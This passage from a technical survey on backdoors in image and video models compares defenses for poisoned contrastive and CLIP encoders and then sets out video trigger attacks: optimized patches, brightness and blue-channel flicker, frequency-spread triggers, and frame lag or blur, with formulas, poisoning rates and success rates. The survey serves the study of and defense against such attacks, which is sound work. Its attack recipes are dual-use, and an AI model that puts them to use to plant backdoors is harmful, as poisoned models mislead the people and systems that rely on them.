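| Patch with false captions, CLIP | 100% / 0% | 85% / 69% | 98% / 8% |
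| BadCLIP (Liang, Zhu and colleagues) | 85% / 15% | 80% / 75% | 92% / 19% |

The two sets of results for DeDe differ sharply. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, because they used 224×224 pixels and understood the original work to have used 64×64. But Hou and colleagues report using 32×32 for their SimCLR encoders and 224×224 for CLIP, so image size could explain the drop for DRUPE but not the one for the patch attack on CLIP. The original figures may therefore depend on conditions that a new user would not reproduce.

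DEFUSE is more consistent across attacks, including DRUPE, but it has too many false positives to block inputs automatically. At a false positive rate of 20%, a service would reject one ordinary image in five. Triggered inputs are also likely to be rare in practice. When only 1% of the images had triggers and DEFUSE could remove at most 10% of all images, it found 93% of the triggered images for the patch attack on CLIP, but 44% for Saha and colleagues' patch attack and 39% for BadEncoder. Training an extra classifier with the help of 10,000 clean images raised all three figures to at least 99.8%, though a defender may not have that many.

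DEFUSE also assumes that Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 are clean. A user who trusts DINOv2 could often use it instead of the suspect encoder, so DEFUSE is most useful for encoders that are hard to replace, such as CLIP's image encoder, which is matched to a text encoder.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector against an attacker who knows exactly how it works and adds noise to a triggered image to raise its score. The share of correct rankings fell to 78%, and adding random noise to the images before the check brought it back to 90%. The test used only 50 images and an attacker who had not prepared for the random noise, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a more persistent attacker.

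The generator can also clean an input instead of flagging it. Chen and colleagues partly covered triggered images with noise, let the generator restore them, and gave the results to the backdoored CLIP model. The attack success rate fell from 95.2% to 8.0% for the ordinary patch and from 88.9% to 0% for BadCLIP, but the model then classified only 22% and 28% of the images correctly, respectively.

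### Removing a backdoor from an encoder

A user who suspects that an encoder has a backdoor but has no substitute for it can try to repair it. Saha and colleagues proposed distillation, which trains a new encoder on clean, unlabeled images to reproduce how the poisoned encoder relates them to one another. Because these images don't contain the trigger, the new encoder is unlikely to learn the poisoned encoder's response to it. They reported that distillation neutralized their attack. It requires a new training run, however, and the new encoder can learn only what the clean images cover.

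SSL-Cleanse can repair a backdoored encoder instead of training a new one. It makes two views of a clean image and adds a reconstructed trigger to one half of the time. It then trains the encoder to give that view features close to those the original encoder gives the clean view, so the encoder learns to ignore the trigger. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this cut attack success rates from 32–82% to less than 2%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average. The repair took about seven minutes on ImageNet-100. However, it requires the detector to find a trigger first, and the detector missed a quarter of the backdoored encoders.

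#### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images. In Li and colleagues' supervised model, deleting about 240 neurons from the last layer before the classifier reduced the success rate of a ripple attack to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack required deleting almost all of the neurons. One would expect this if the same neurons respond to both the trigger and the class.

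Channel-Lipschitz pruning works better, although it uses only the weights. For each channel of a convolutional layer, it computes an upper limit on how much the channel's output can change when the input changes slightly. It then deletes channels whose limit exceeds μ + *u*σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the limits in that layer and *u* is a setting. With a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, setting *u* to 2.4 removes every channel with a limit above 1.48. This assumes that a faint trigger can control the output only through unusually sensitive channels.

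Li and colleagues tested pruning against CTRL on CIFAR-10. With the pruning setting at 2.4, the attack succeeded 14.3% of the time and clean accuracy was 80.4%. In their main test on SimCLR, the attack had succeeded 98.3% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 82.1%. The useful settings run only from 2.2 to 3.0, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for the supervised attack. They chose 2.4 by measuring clean accuracy at many settings and finding where the curve bends. The pruning needs no data, but choosing the setting this way requires labeled images.

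Pruning can also weaken a backdoor that remains after data filtering. After the stricter DBSCAN filter, the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time. Li and colleagues then pruned the retrained encoder, which cut the success rate to 12.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance, but also lowered clean accuracy from 81.8% to about 79.6%.

Fine-tuning for a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. Li and colleagues pretrained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, then trained only a new classifier on CIFAR-10. The resulting model was 53.3% accurate on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. Fine-tuning all the weights sometimes helps, but CTRL largely survived it, and Poison-then-Hide is designed to become active after fine-tuning.

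#### Changing the order of neurons

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its repair on the fact that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights does not change what the network computes. Suppose one neuron responds to fur and another to wheels, and a copy of the network has them in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights would produce two neurons that each respond to a mixture of fur and wheels.

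The defender copies the backdoored encoder and reorders the copy's neurons to match the original's as poorly as possible. The next step is to train a curved path between the original weights, θ_A, and the reordered ones, θ_B:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_M + t^2\,\theta_B.$$

Training adjusts only θ_M, using the ordinary pretraining task and clean images, so that networks all along the path perform well. This training does nothing to preserve the response to the trigger, and that response weakens away from the two ends of the path. For encoders, the defender picks the network at *t* = 0.25, a mixture of 56% θ_A, 38% θ_M and 6% θ_B.

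This network also does worse on clean images. To recover the lost accuracy, the defender reorders its neurons to match the original encoder's, trains another path between the two, and again takes the network at *t* = 0.25. Peng and colleagues run the whole procedure twice. They prove that the initial reordering raises an upper limit on the loss for triggered images, but this does not guarantee a higher loss, so the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

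They tested it on SimCLR encoders that BadEncoder had altered, using 5% of the clean training data. With CIFAR-10 encoders, the results were as follows:

| Downstream task | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.7% → 4.4% | 76.7% → 71.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.8% → 1.7% | 81.1% → 77.6% |
| House numbers | 98.7% → 10.3% | 63.1% → 64.1% |

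An older repair, which also trains a path between two networks but doesn't reorder the neurons, left the attack with a success rate of 65.6% on house numbers, but only 7.9% and 0.5% on the other two tasks. The new method's main advantage is therefore its consistency, though it lowers clean accuracy by up to 5.6 points. For CLIP, whose training data is not public, Peng and colleagues used about 120,000 captioned images from another dataset.

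### Choosing a defense

The choice depends on what the defender has and which attack seems most likely. "Patch poisoning" in the table means Saha and colleagues' attack.

| What the defender has | Method | Attacks caught or removed | Attacks missed or not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and a labeled task | Neural Cleanse | BadEncoder, if the task includes the target class; patch poisoning in one of two tests | CTRL; targets outside the task |
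| Inputs and a downstream classifier | STRIP | Neither poisoning attack tested | Missed patch poisoning and CTRL |
| Encoder and 50 or more unlabeled images | DECREE | BadEncoder, CorruptEncoder, false captions in CLIP | Missed patch poisoning, CTRL and DRUPE |
| Encoder and unlabeled images equal to 5–10% of the training set | SSL-Cleanse, detection and repair | Patch poisoning (69% of encoders), CTRL (81%) | BadEncoder and DRUPE not tested |
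| Encoder, inputs and about 50,000 unlabeled images | DeDe | All five attacks in the original test, including DRUPE | Missed 62% of DRUPE's triggered inputs in a later test |
| Encoder, inputs, public images and a public image generator | DEFUSE | 76–98% of triggered inputs for seven attacks, including DRUPE | Up to about 23% false positives; weaker when triggers are rare |
| Encoder and clean unlabeled images | Distillation | Patch poisoning | Attacks on the weights not tested |
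| Encoder and labeled images | Fine-pruning | Supervised backdoors | Failed on CTRL |
| Encoder and labeled images to choose the setting | Channel-Lipschitz pruning | CTRL, reduced to 14.3% | BadEncoder and DRUPE not tested |
| Encoder and 5% of the training data, known to be clean | Weight symmetry | BadEncoder, reduced to 1.7–10.3% on CIFAR-10 encoders | DRUPE not tested |

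## Carrying image attacks over to video classifiers

A video is a sequence of images, so an attacker can stamp the patch from an image attack on every frame. The first two groups to try this disagreed about whether it works. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, found that a clean-label image attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time on UCF-101. Hammoud and colleagues (2023) reported that five image triggers each succeeded more than 99% of the time on the same dataset. Both results can be right because the two groups assumed attackers with very different capabilities.

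### What video changes for the attacker

Zhao and colleagues list four conditions under which they expect image attacks to fail: inputs with more dimensions, high resolution, many classes with few examples each, and labels that the attacker must leave correct. The usual video datasets meet the first three, and whether the fourth holds depends on the attacker.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a clip of 32 color frames at 224×224 pixels has about 4.8 million. This gives the classifier many more ways to recognize an action without the trigger. But the triggers cover a similar share of each image or frame. Zhao and colleagues' standard 20×20-pixel patch covers 0.8% of a frame, and Turner and colleagues' 3×3 pattern covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image.

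Video datasets can have few examples per class. UCF-101 has 13,320 videos in 101 classes, or about 130 per class. These are less varied than that number suggests, because each class consists of 25 groups of four to seven videos that share features such as the background or the actors (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, *UCF101*, 2012). In Zhao and colleagues' training set, the class "apply eye makeup" had 101 videos, compared with 5,000 images per class in CIFAR-10. A clean-label attacker targeting this class can alter only those 101 videos, about 1% of the training set.

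Frame sampling can skip a trigger that is in only a few frames. In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) test on ten evenly spaced clips from each video, with three crops of each clip. The average UCF-101 video has about 180 frames. With clips of 32 consecutive frames, a single triggered frame in the middle of such a video would appear in about two of the ten clips. The other eight would still favor the true class when the classifier pools its predictions.

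Cropping can remove the trigger too. During training, Feichtenhofer and colleagues resize each video so that its shorter side is between 256 and 320 pixels, then take a random 224×224 crop. If the resized frame is 341×256 pixels and has a 20×20 patch in the bottom right corner, only about 10% of the crops would include any part of the patch, and almost none would include all of it. The three crops used in testing are larger and together cover the whole frame, but the patch would appear in only one of them.

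### Why the two results differ

Zhao and colleagues started with Turner and colleagues' image attack. They slightly distorted 30% of the videos in the target class, "apply eye makeup", stamped the same patch on every frame, and left the labels unchanged. They fine-tuned I3D on the poisoned dataset. The attack's success rate was 1.1% for this target class and between 0% and 3.8% for nine others.

Hammoud and colleagues also fine-tuned I3D, and they also used the first class in the dataset as the target. But their attacker changes the labels and alters far more videos:

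| | Zhao and colleagues, image attack | Hammoud and colleagues, patch |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned videos | Correct | Changed to the target class |
| Poisoning rate | 0.3% | 10% |
| Poisoned videos | 30 | Roughly 1,000 |
| Frames per clip | 64 | 32 |
| Attack success rate | 1.1% | 99.6% |

The labels are probably the main reason for the gap. The network can easily ignore a patch on correctly labeled videos, as with Turner and colleagues' images. Zhao and colleagues' I3D model was 91.5% accurate on clean videos, so it could recognize eye makeup without using the patch. If the attacker labels a cycling video as "apply eye makeup", the patch is the only useful clue to that label.

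The poisoning rate also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the labels and varied the rate in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, using a faint trigger spread over time. At 1%, the attack worked on only one of four models, with a success rate of about 80%. At 5%, it exceeded 90% on two of them. A visible patch might need fewer videos, but neither Zhao's group nor Hammoud's varied the labels and the poisoning rate separately, so their results do not show how much each contributes.

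Li, Wang and colleagues also found high success rates independently when they applied the same five kinds of image trigger to SlowFast. With changed labels and a poisoning rate of 20%, success rates ranged from 83.4% to 99.9% on UCF-101.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that image attacks are far less effective on video was therefore too broad. Hammoud and colleagues point out that it was based on clean-label attacks with a visible patch. But they did not test a clean-label attack themselves, so their results do not refute the conclusion for attacks of that kind.

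The two papers also consider different attackers. Hammoud and colleagues' attacker trains the model for the victim, so nobody else needs to see the altered labels. Someone who can only contribute videos to a dataset would have trouble hiding this attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the "apply eye makeup" class would contain roughly 1,000 mislabeled videos and 100 real ones, about ten times as many as a typical class. An attacker limited to contributing videos therefore has much more reason to want a clean-label attack that works.

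### A patch that already suggests the target class

Zhao and colleagues' own clean-label attack has two parts, both of which use a video classifier trained on clean data. The first part optimizes the patch so that this classifier already associates it with the target class. If *x*ⱼ is a video, *t* the pattern of the patch, and *m* a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacker minimizes

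$$L(t) = -\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log F_y\big((1-m)\,x_j + m\,t\big),$$

where *F*ᵧ is the clean classifier's probability for the target class *y*. If the classifier gives a patched cycling video a 1% probability of showing eye makeup, that video contributes 4.6 to the loss. If a better patch raises the probability to 90%, the contribution falls to 0.1.

The attacker adjusts the patch in 2,000 small steps, using ten randomly chosen videos at each step to lower the loss. The result is one patch that works on many videos, with a pattern that changes from frame to frame.

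The second part weakens the original content of the videos to be poisoned, as Turner and colleagues did with images, so that the network relies more on the patch. Before adding the patch, the attacker looks for a faint distortion η that makes the clean classifier do badly on the video:

$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty<16}\; -\log F_y(x+\eta).$$

Under the limit, no color value changes by 16 or more out of 255. The distortion often makes the classifier confident that the video shows some other action. Another version pushes the classifier toward giving all classes the same probability.

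Zhao and colleagues tested each part on UCF-101, with a 20×20 patch and 30% of the target class poisoned. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Trigger | No distortion | Distorted toward another class | Distorted toward equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random pattern in each frame | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Optimized patch | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |

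The optimized patch accounts for most of the attack's success. Distorting the videos raised the optimized patch's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points but did not help an ordinary patch. On HMDB-51, the optimized patch succeeded 69.2% of the time alone and about 81% of the time with either distortion. Across ten target classes on UCF-101, the full attack's success rate ranged from 70.2% for "horse race" to 91.3% for "playing dhol", a kind of drum.

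A patch optimized against a clean model might fool a model that has no backdoor, as some optimized triggers do with image encoders. This is unlikely to explain most of these results, because Zhao and colleagues report that the attack's success rate dropped sharply when they poisoned less than 20% of the class.

They also tried the method on still images from VOC2012, which has 20 classes and about 400 images per class. The optimized patch again did better than Turner and colleagues' attack on these images, which were 224×224 pixels. Clean-label attacks on video may therefore be difficult more because inputs are large and examples are scarce than because video has a time dimension.

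#### Patch size and augmentation

Larger patches make the attack more successful. Against I3D on UCF-101, the success rate rose from 61.2% with a 16×16 patch to 93.7% with a 28×28 patch. The paper gives the area of the smaller patch as 0.005% of the image, but the percent sign is a mistake. The patch covers 256 of the frame's 50,176 pixels, or about 0.5%.

The paper appears to make the same slip when it reports a 68.1% success rate at a poisoning rate of "0.001%", which would be a tenth of a video in a training set of about 10,000. The intended rate is probably 0.1%, or about ten videos. Even at 0.1%, the result is hard to reconcile with the statement that success drops sharply when less than 20% of the class is poisoned, since ten videos are only about 10% of the class.

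Random sampling, cropping and rotation of the frames during training lowered the success rate by almost a third, from 82.2% to 56.3%. The optimized patch is therefore more robust than Turner and colleagues' one-corner pattern, which augmentation made useless. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attacker can compensate by poisoning more videos, though their own results show that this has limits.

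#### Why poisoning the whole class fails

The attack's success rate stayed above 60% when 20% to 70% of the target class was poisoned. It dropped sharply when more than 70% was poisoned and was close to zero at 100%.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that this happens because the patch imitates what a clean model has learned about the class. The imitation works only if the victim's model learns similar features, which it can do only from clean videos of the class. If every video of the class is poisoned, the model learns something else that the videos have in common, and the patch no longer resembles what the model associates with eye makeup.

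This explains why clean examples help, but not why the model ignores a patch that appears in every training video of the class. Turner and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. When they poisoned all the images of a class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every clean test image of that class. The distortion in Zhao and colleagues' videos may explain the difference. When every training video of the class is poisoned, every one is also distorted, so the model could learn to recognize the distortion instead of the patch, and adding only the patch to a test video would fail. But Turner and colleagues' images were distorted too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

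#### What the attacker has to know

Zhao and colleagues made their patches and distortions with clean models of the same architectures as the victim's, trained on the same datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues object that it is impractical to assume an attacker has the clean training set. The objection is weak for a public benchmark such as UCF-101 but much stronger for a company's private surveillance footage.

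Research on images suggests that an attacker can succeed with less knowledge of the victim's model and training data. Turner and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 images using a model with a different architecture, trained on another dataset. The attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than stamping the trigger on undistorted images. *Narcissus* requires only examples of the target class.

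The newest of these attacks, *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), calculates a faint trigger pattern from a formula, without using any data or model. Poisoning 20 CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the training set, gave a success rate of 95.72%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, poisoning 0.4% of the training set gave more than 83%. That is about 40% of one class, so the attack still poisoned a share of the target class similar to Zhao and colleagues' 30%.

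All of these results are for still images. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues still use Zhao and colleagues' attack as their example of a clean-label backdoor in video. It is therefore an open question whether such an attack can work on video without the victim's training data.

### Static and per-frame triggers

An attacker who can change the labels does not need an optimized patch. Hammoud and colleagues took five triggers from earlier work on images: a small patch, a picture blended faintly into the frame, a pattern of waves, a slight warping of the frame, and a change to two of the frame's frequencies. They applied each one both as a static trigger, which is the same in every frame, and as a per-frame trigger, which changes between frames, for example by moving the patch or warping each frame differently.

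For I3D, with a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rates were as follows:

| Trigger | UCF-101, static | UCF-101, per-frame | HMDB-51, static | HMDB-51, per-frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.6% | 99.97% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Blended picture or noise | 99.3% | 99.4% | 86.7% | 96.0% |
| Waves | 99.97% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Warping | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Frequencies | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% |

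Clean accuracy did not fall on UCF-101 and fell by at most 2.6 percentage points on HMDB-51.

Hammoud and colleagues write that per-frame triggers almost always improve both the success rate and clean accuracy, but their results support only the claim about success rate. They made 15 comparisons, including some on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of videos whose actions have recognizable sounds. The per-frame version had a higher success rate in 11 but higher clean accuracy in only five. Most of the differences are tiny. The largest, for the blended trigger on HMDB-51, may have another cause, because the static version blends in a picture while the per-frame version blends in random noise.

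The attacks also worked on the other two architectures. With UCF-101, the patch succeeded 99.5% of the time on SlowFast and 97.8% on TSM, and the wave and frequency triggers succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on both. These models combine frames differently, but this makes little difference when every frame contains the whole trigger. Researchers still apply image triggers to video frames as a baseline. For example, *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) compares its own attack with several of these triggers.

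### How many frames need the trigger

Altering fewer frames makes the trigger harder to notice, but it also gives the classifier less to respond to. In the supplement to their paper, Hammoud and colleagues put static triggers in 1, 8 or 16 of the 32 frames in a clip, using the same number in training and testing. These are the success rates for I3D on UCF-101:

| Trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames |
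|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Blended picture | 65.2% | 96.3% | 98.6% |
| Waves | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| Warping | 69.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| Frequencies | 3.5% | 3.8% | 95.0% |

The patch and the waves need only one frame, while the frequency trigger fails completely until it is in many frames. With the trigger in eight frames, changing its frequencies from frame to frame raised the success rate from 3.8% to 96.3%. The frequency trigger was much weaker on Kinetics-Sounds, where in 16 frames it succeeded 6% of the time when static and 60% when it changed.

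Hammoud and colleagues then varied the number of triggered frames separately in training and testing. Models trained with one triggered frame per clip had the best overall attack success rates, whether the test clips had 1, 8, 16 or 32 triggered frames. The number of triggered frames in the test clip affected the success rate more than the number in training.

This is probably because a video classifier combines evidence from all the frames. If all 32 frames contain the trigger during training, the model can learn to respond only to a strong combined signal, and a single triggered frame at test time may be too weak. If the model has learned to respond to one triggered frame, extra ones only strengthen the signal. Training with one triggered frame therefore prepares the model for the worst case, in which sampling keeps only one. The advice doesn't apply to every trigger, since the model did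 not learn the frequency trigger from a single frame.

Triggering only one frame per video is also hard for an attacker who doesn't control the training. Hammoud and colleagues added their triggers after sampling the clips, so every poisoned clip contained the trigger. If an attacker instead planted 180-frame videos with one triggered frame each, most 32-frame training clips would miss that frame, and the model would train on mislabeled clips without the trigger. The attacker would have to put the trigger in many more frames.

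Hammoud and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the processing steps can avoid sampling and cropping at test time by submitting a video that already has the right length and frame size. A system that requires longer videos would prevent this. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem, in which the attacker adds a trigger to 32 frames and the victim then keeps only 16. Their trigger, which is spread over the whole video, still succeeded 96.4% of the time against S3D, another convolutional model.

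## Video triggers in time, motion and sound

An attacker can trigger a backdoor in a video model using properties that a single image lacks, such as changes in brightness between frames, motion, or sound. In some of these attacks, a person inspecting the frames one at a time would find nothing wrong.

### Flickering light

The earliest of these attacks targeted face login systems. An impostor can hold a phone up to the camera and play a video of an authorized user, so such systems often include a detector that classifies each video as live or replayed. Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, planted a backdoor in a detector of this kind, with "live" as the target class. Their trigger is a flicker that multiplies every pixel in frame *j* by

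$$1 - \Delta + \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\omega j}{F}\right),$$

where *F* is the number of frames per second, ω the number of flickers per second and Δ the strength. With Δ = 0.05, the brightness varies between 90% and 100% of its original value.

Bhalerao and colleagues presented a video backdoor attack at a 2019 workshop on multimedia signal processing. Zhao and colleagues described their 2020 patch attack as, to the best of their knowledge, the first work on video backdoors, but that can be true only for action recognition.

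Because the flicker changes every pixel by the same factor, any crop of the frame contains the whole trigger. Bhalerao and colleagues simulated a camera filming a handheld screen. Rotating, zooming and slanting the picture did not affect the attack, and changing the contrast weakened it only slightly.

When the attacker also changed the labels, altering 3% of the training data was enough for the attack to work. With 20% altered, flickers of at least 4 per second succeeded every time. The training flicker in that test had a strength of 0.2, which makes the brightness swing between 60% and 100%, so a person would probably notice it. Strong flickers sometimes fooled even a detector trained on clean data, so the backdoor does not account for all of the attack's success. The clean-label version was much weaker, with a success rate only a little over 50% even when half of the live videos were altered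 and the flicker was stronger at test time.

#### A flicker in the blue channel

Three years later, *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) made the clean-label attack far more successful. It applied the flicker only to the blue channel, because the eye is less sensitive to blue light than to red or green. The flicker alternates from one frame to the next, which is the fastest rate possible. At the training strength of 0.07, every second frame loses 14% of its blue.

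They also trained a stand-in detector and chose to poison the live videos that it was least sure were live. These videos give a network weak evidence for their label, so the flicker is more useful to it. Turner and colleagues had distorted images for the same reason, and Guo and colleagues also tried combining the two methods. The table shows the attack success rates when they poisoned 40% of the live videos, or about 10% of the training set.

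| Videos poisoned | Test flicker as strong as in training (0.07) | Stronger test flicker (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Hardest to classify | 74.8% | 97.8% |
| Hardest to classify, also distorted | 80.2% | 98.2% |

Choosing the right videos accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The distortion helped more at a lower poisoning rate. With 30% of the live videos poisoned and the stronger flicker at test time, it raised the success rate from 78.5% to 98.5%.

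The stand-in detector had a different architecture from the victim's, so the attacker does not need to know the victim's model. But finding the hardest videos requires access to most of the training data. The attack also lowered clean accuracy from 99% to about 96% at the 40% rate. When the victim used I3D, clean accuracy fell to between 93% and 94%.

In these tests, Guo and colleagues added the flicker to videos that a camera had already recorded from a screen or a printed photo. A real impostor would have to add it before playing the video to the camera, and the camera might not capture a flicker that alternates on every frame. If each camera frame captures light from two consecutive screen frames, the bright and dark blue levels average out. The slower flicker that Bhalerao and colleagues used should be less affected by this averaging.

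Bhalerao and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could vary the lighting in the room instead of editing the video. This would allow an attack on a live camera, but they did not test the idea. A camera's automatic exposure might cancel part of the effect.

### A trigger spread over frequencies

A flicker has one frequency in time and looks the same everywhere in the frame. The temporal-distributed attack by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) uses thousands of frequencies at once, in both space and time. It treats the whole clip as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern *b*ₙ has a weight *r*ₙ, which measures how much of that pattern the clip contains. The attacker adds a constant δ to the weights in a chosen set *I*, then adds the patterns up again:

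$$\tilde v = \Pi\!\left(\sum_{n}\big(r_n + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[n\in I]\big)\,b_n\right).$$

The term **1**[*n* ∈ *I*] is 1 for the chosen patterns and 0 for the others. The function Π turns the results into valid pixel values between 0 and 255.

A pixel might have brightness values of 100, 120, 110 and 90 over four frames. These values are the sum of a constant 105, −5 times the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), 15 times the pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), and 0 times the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). If the attacker raises just the last weight from 0 to 4, all four frames change by only 4 levels each, to 104, 116, 114 and 86.

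In the main experiments, Li, Wang and colleagues added 50,000 to each of 6,250 weights. A clip of 32 frames at 224×224 pixels has about 1.6 million weights, so raising one of them by 50,000 changes a pixel by only about 0.03. According to their measurements of image quality, the whole trigger typically changed a pixel by about 2 levels out of 255.

They altered 20% of the training videos and changed the labels, with these attack success rates:

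| Model | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Greek Sign Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 97.9% | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| R(2+1)D | 99.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
| S3D | 96.9% | 90.4% | 100% |
| I3D | 97.3% | 85.0% | 99.5% |

The experiments included sign language because a backdoor could make a model misclassify a sign such as "help" as "fine". The attack also succeeded 97.8% of the time against the video transformer TimeSformer on UCF-101.

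Clean accuracy usually fell by less than 5 percentage points, but it fell by 7.5 points for R(2+1)D on UCF-101 and 7.6 points for I3D on HMDB-51. The success rate depends somewhat on the kind of wave. For I3D on HMDB-51, it rose from 85.0% to 96.8% with patterns based on cosines and to 99.4% with patterns based on wavelets, and both lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. Even patterns from random matrices worked, with a success rate of 90.5% on SlowFast.

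The share of spatial patterns an attacker must change at each chosen frequency depends on the victim's model. With 5% of the videos poisoned, changing 1.2% of the patterns gave a success rate of around 80% on SlowFast and R(2+1)D, but S3D did not learn the backdoor until the attacker changed 14%.

#### When the victim drops frames

Dropping frames can completely change a trigger of this kind. If the victim keeps only the first and third frames in the four-frame example, the pixel is 4 levels brighter in both, so the alternation becomes a constant brightening. But the attack still worked in the test described earlier, where the victim kept only half of the frames, probably because Li, Wang and colleagues dropped frames the same way in training and testing. The model then learns whatever pattern remains, and the same pattern appears in the test videos. Dropping frames differently at test time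 would be a harder test. Li, Wang and colleagues also report that the attack still works after random preprocessing of the videos.

#### A puzzle in the frequency numbers

Li, Wang and colleagues write that they added the trigger by changing frequencies 35 to 44 along the time axis, after reducing each video to 32 frames. But a 32-frame clip has only 32 frequencies in time, numbered 0 to 31. Some of their other experiments use frequency numbers as high as 99.

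Fourier frequencies repeat, but treating 35 as equivalent to 3 doesn't fit the results. The range from 90 to 99 would then include the slowest frequencies, yet the paper treats it as the fastest range and reports that most models learn the trigger less well there. A transform over a longer video would have enough frequencies, but it would contradict the stated procedure. The success rates may still be correct, but the frequency numbers are not enough to tell how fast the trigger changes.

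### Frequencies that the attacker never used

Li, Wang and colleagues also found that the backdoor responds to triggers the attacker never used in training, an effect they call "collateral damage". They trained models with the trigger at frequencies 35 to 44, in their numbering, and tested them with the same kind of change at other frequencies. Lower frequencies set off the backdoor in all four models. At higher frequencies the success rate gradually declined. It dropped quickly above 50 for SlowFast but stayed high for R(2+1)D.

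They think it comes from the last step of making the trigger, which forces pixel values into the valid range. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 253 in all four frames, and the attacker adds the alternating pattern from the earlier example. The values should become 257, 249, 257 and 249, but the maximum is 255, so they become 255, 249, 255 and 249. The changes are +2, −4, +2 and −4, which is an alternation of ±3 levels plus a constant darkening of 1. The attacker did not choose this darkening, but it is present in the poisoned videos, and the model may learn to respond to it.

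This explanation is plausible but untested. Poisoning only videos without very dark or very bright pixels could test it, because little clipping would occur. The model might instead have learned a general rule, such as responding to any faint, regular pattern that ordinary videos lack. The effect also depends on the kind of wave, since cosine patterns produced unintended responses mainly at middle frequencies instead of low ones.

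A backdoor that responds to many patterns is less precise than its maker intended. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that this could make it easier to detect, but they leave the question open.

### Lag, glitches and blur

An attacker can also choose a trigger that looks like an ordinary technical fault. Hammoud and colleagues used frame lag, compression glitches and motion blur. Lag is the clearest example of a trigger that exists only in time, because each frame can be a genuine, unaltered picture that appears at the wrong moment. The lag was two frames on UCF-101 and three on the other datasets. With changed labels and a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rates for I3D were as follows:

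| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame lag | 97.2% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Compression glitch | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Motion blur | 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. On UCF-101, the three triggers also succeeded at least 99.5% of the time against SlowFast and at least 97.9% against TSM. Shifting features between neighboring frames is apparently enough for TSM to detect a lag.

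These triggers resemble ordinary video faults, so a viewer who notices a stutter is likely to blame the connection. But real videos also stutter and blur, so ordinary users could set off the backdoor by accident. The high clean accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the test videos may contain few such faults. The main experiments don't measure how often natural lag or blur makes the model predict the target class. A user who tested the model on poor-quality videos might discover the backdoor without looking for it.

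### Models that also receive motion

Some video classifiers have a second network that receives optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between frames. The flow is computed from the color frames, so a trigger in them also changes the flow, but the attacker does not directly control how.

Zhao and colleagues tested their optimized patch on a model of this kind. They added the patch to the color frames of UCF-101 videos, computed optical flow from the patched frames, trained an I3D network on each input, and averaged the two networks' outputs. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the color network, 15.2% on the flow network, and 54.7% on the combined model.

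A model trained on color frames associates the patch's colors and shapes with eye makeup, but computing optical flow discards the colors and keeps only apparent movement. Because the patch changes from frame to frame, it still produces some movement in the corner of the picture, but nothing makes that movement resemble someone applying makeup.

The attack can succeed after the two networks' predictions are averaged, even if it rarely fools the flow network alone, because a confident network can outweigh an uncertain one. Suppose the color network gives the target class a probability of 90% and the true class 5%, while the flow network gives them 5% and 60%. The averages are 47.5% for the target class and 32.5% for the true class, so the attack succeeds even though the flow network classified the video correctly.

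Zhao and colleagues also used a trigger designed only for color, so their results do not show that adding a flow network is a reliable defense. An attacker who expects a flow network could optimize the patch for both color and flow, or use a trigger that directly affects movement. In a lagging video, for example, the flow would show no movement while a frame repeats and then a sudden jump.

### Sound

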